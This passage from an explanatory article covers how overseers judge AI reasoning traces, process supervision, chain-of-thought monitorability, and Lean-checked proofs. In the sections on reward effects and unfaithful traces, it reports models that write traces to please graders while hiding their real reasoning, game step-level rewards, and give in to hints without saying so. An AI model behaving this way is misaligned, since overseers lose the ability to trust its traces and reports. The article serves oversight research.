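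If the model used sound reasoning that it didn't write down, the overseer can rely on its answers to similar questions. The overseer should record the ability but still give the flawed trace no reward. Recording the ability matters most when it is dangerous. A developer who judged a model only by the steps it wrote could wrongly conclude that it can't plan a cyberattack. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for tests of how well models reason without writing anything down.

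The overseer should also ask for an argument that someone can check. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes asking a model to expand or clarify parts of its proofs after experts commented on them. A good second version makes the result safer to use, though the model may have found the missing steps only when asked.

The overseer can use an answer that the model reliably recalls, but should independently check a lucky answer first. In both cases, the overseer should withhold reward for the reasoning and retest the model before crediting it with any ability. Asking for 15% of 60 is a good retest here. The correct answer is 9, but a model that repeats the old answer will give 12, and so will one that actually multiplies by 0.2.

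### While the explanation is unknown

An overseer often has to decide whether to credit the model with an ability before running any tests, and the sensible choice then depends on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance the model has a sound unwritten method and a 70% chance it was lucky or recalled the answer. Accepting then carries a 70% chance of crediting the model with an ability it lacks, while rejecting carries a 30% chance of overlooking one it has.

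| Decision | Cost of wrong acceptance | Cost of wrong rejection | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model do similar work unsupervised | 10 | 1 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Take precautions against a dangerous ability | 1 | 10 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |

On the same evidence, the overseer should not rely on the ability but should take precautions in case the model has it. Given these losses, letting the model work unsupervised makes sense only if the chance that it has the ability exceeds 10/11 (about 91%), while precautions make sense once that chance exceeds 1/11 (about 9%).

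The table also gives an upper limit on how much effort to put into testing. A perfect test would prevent both mistakes, so it is worth at most the expected loss of the option with the lower expected loss, which is 0.3 for the first decision and 0.7 for the second.

Wrongly rejecting an answer sometimes does very little harm. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the model can try again.

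### What helped small models

Advani's January 2026 study covers 10,734 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered primary-school word problems, science questions, and questions that required combining facts from several documents. Three other models scored each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and Advani counted a trace as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% to 69% of right answers had flawed traces, depending on the model.

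The cut-off applies to the average step score, so a long trace can pass with an error that would make a short one count as flawed. One wholly wrong step lowers the average to 0.75 in a four-step trace, which counts as flawed, but only to 0.9 in a ten-step trace, which passes even if that step ruins the argument.

Advani then tried three ways of improving the traces:

- Supplying relevant facts raised the scores by 0.23 to 0.93 standard deviations on the word problems and the multi-document questions, but made almost no difference on the science questions.
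- Asking the model to criticize and correct its own reasoning lowered the scores by 0.14 standard deviations on average.
- Telling it to verify each step before continuing lowered them by 0.15.

Advani suggests that small models asked to reflect produce text that looks like reflection and introduce new mistakes. The evidence for this mechanism is weak because it relies on shares of the flawed steps. Calculation errors fell from 60% to 56% while invented facts and logical leaps rose, but when one share falls, others must rise. The main results are more useful, but Advani supplied facts already known to be the right ones, which a real search would not always find, and larger models may be better at criticizing themselves.

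Advani also trained a small classifier to flag flawed traces in a few milliseconds. It caught 87% of them, and 88% of its flags were correct. If it did equally well on 1,000 right answers of which 582 had flawed traces, the average rate in the study, it would catch 506, miss 76 and wrongly flag 69 sound ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 were flawed, at the same error rates it would correctly flag about 44 traces and wrongly flag about 157. The classifier is therefore better for choosing which traces to check than for rejecting traces outright.

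### Rewarding the steps

Process supervision gives a model feedback on its intermediate steps as well as, or instead of, its final answer. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) traces it to work by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lightman's team released a large set of step-by-step labels and showed that process supervision can improve mathematical reasoning. The team also thought it was safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, according to a passage quoted on LessWrong's page about *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

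Step labels are expensive, but developers may need fewer of them now. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a checker trained on just 3,200 solutions, labeled only for whether the outcome was right. The checker writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. It scored 77.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a checker can find the first wrong step. Earlier checkers trained on outcomes had done badly on this test.

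Penalizing flawed traces can also improve accuracy. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an outcome reward. Its accuracy rose, but about 30% of its right answers had flawed traces throughout training. When the researchers penalized these as much as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate.

They then looked for a way to keep the early gains. Their method gives a right answer 1 if its trace is sound and 0 if its trace is flawed, and gives a wrong answer −1. Training favours attempts that score above the average for the problem. Early on, ten attempts might include one sound answer, two flawed ones and seven wrong ones. The average is then −0.6, so training encourages the flawed answers. Later there might be six sound, two flawed and two wrong, with an average of 0.4, so training discourages the flawed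 answers. This switch happens when sound answers begin to outnumber wrong ones.

With this reward, the models wrote fewer flawed traces and did better on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. So an overseer training a weak model may want to give lucky answers some reward at first.

Ding and colleagues used another version of the reward, which scored each attempt by the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about and skip the rest, which left gaps in its arguments. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that feedback on steps can also produce unnecessarily long reasoning. These rewards also depend on the grader. A grader that excuses flaws when the answer is right would teach the model to write flawed arguments.

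### When rewards make traces less informative

Korbak and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, warn that rewarding a trace directly may make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. If a grader scores the trace as well as the answer, the model can score higher by writing what the grader likes. In the percentage example, it might learn to write 0.15 × 80 = 12 while still getting the 12 exactly as before. The trace would then be valid, but the overseer would lose the clue that something else produced the answer.

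Korbak and colleagues don't reject process supervision, since it might also make models reason more safely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, takes a similar position. It advises developers not to train traces to "look nice", other things being equal, but accepts that process supervision may prove worth the loss of monitorability.

Developers have also rewarded traces by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says Anthropic exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected two other models. OpenAI made a similar mistake and investigated the effects. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* thought OpenAI's evidence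 removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models.

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rewards meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model rely on its trace. One type gave extra reward if the answer changed when the researchers cut the trace short, and another if it changed when they inserted errors. Their own reward depended on how much less likely the answer became when they shuffled the steps. Like Young, they then checked how often traces acknowledged hints that had changed an answer.

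| Reward | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles | Traces that acknowledged the hint | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.0% | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Right answer only | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| Right answer, plus sensitivity to cutting | 34.2% | 4.8% | 0.154 |
| Right answer, plus sensitivity to planted errors | 43.0% | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| Right answer, plus sensitivity to scrambling | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

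Rewarding the model for changing its answer when its trace was cut taught it to write less. Its traces averaged 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 after ordinary outcome training, and only 27% explicitly derived the answer. Rewarding the model for changing its answer when errors were planted in its trace made it correct itself less often, presumably because a model that fixes a planted error keeps its answer and loses the reward.

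Scrambling gave the best accuracy and the most acknowledged hints, but also the most sycophancy, meaning the model gave in to hints more often. If the sycophancy score is the share of answers that changed to match a hint, the share that changed without acknowledgement was about 8% before training, 11% after outcome training and 14% after training with scrambling. An overseer who relied on acknowledgements would miss more of these unacknowledged changes than before. Scrambling also undervalues arguments whose steps work in any order, such as checks of separate cases.

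One compromise is to grade a write-up of the reasoning but not the trace itself. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared grading the trace with grading a summary of it on factual questions. Grading every claim in the trace gave inconsistent results, perhaps because the grader treated tentative or corrected steps as final claims. Grading the summary worked better overall, though it may still influence the trace indirectly, since the same model writes both.

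### What an unfaithful trace can still reveal

The research group METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a trace can misdescribe where an answer came from and still contain useful evidence. In one example, a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. The dream is false, but the trace shows the whole calculation.

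METR tested three models on mathematics problems they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, this time with a clue to the answer, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues gave the answer directly, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002.

METR examined 21,272 traces involving clues that the models couldn't use without writing. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither wrote out its steps nor stated that it had used the clue. Another model, which saw the trace but not the clue, detected the use of clues 99.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. The detection rate was still about 99% for clues that a model could understand without writing anything.

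These rates may be too optimistic for ordinary use. METR had to tell the models forcefully to use the clues, which made some traces odd and the clue use easier to detect. The genuine solutions also came from easier problems, so the detector could have told the two apart by noticing when a hopeless attempt suddenly produced the right answer. METR expects simple behaviour, such as agreeing with a user, to leave fewer signs in the trace.

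An overseer should therefore read a flawed trace as evidence even when it can't be a true account. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the related point that failing to mention a hint doesn't necessarily make a trace unfaithful.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, an overseer can ask the model for a proof that a proof assistant such as Lean can check. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, accepts or rejects the whole proof regardless of how confident the model is or how plausible the conclusion looks.

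OpenAI provided Lean proofs for the ten results it announced in August 2026, the collection that includes the lemma with the reversed condition. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, Lean's kernel removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. The written proof also needs checking, since it can contain a slip that the formal proof doesn't.

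Newton's dice problem shows how a translation into Lean can go wrong. Smith's question left out the words "at least", so someone might formalize the bets as exactly one six with 6 dice, exactly two with 12 and exactly three with 18. The chances of winning would then be 0.402, 0.296 and 0.245. Lean would correctly accept a proof that the first bet is best, but the proof would be about a different game, and the mistake would be easy to miss because the first bet is also best in the intended game.

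The kernel can also contain errors. Lean (2026) records a July fix for one that could make it accept a false theorem. Someone had used the error, with AI assistance, to produce an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, according to a postmortem quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Such errors are a reason to run important proofs through a second, separately written checker.

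An overseer can use a theorem if its formal proof is correct and the statement is right. But the overseer can't tell from the proof whether the model recalled it, found it through a long search or followed a person's suggestion. To judge the model's ability, the overseer also needs to know how many attempts it made and how much help it had. For some of the First Proof problems, for example, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, as judged by people.
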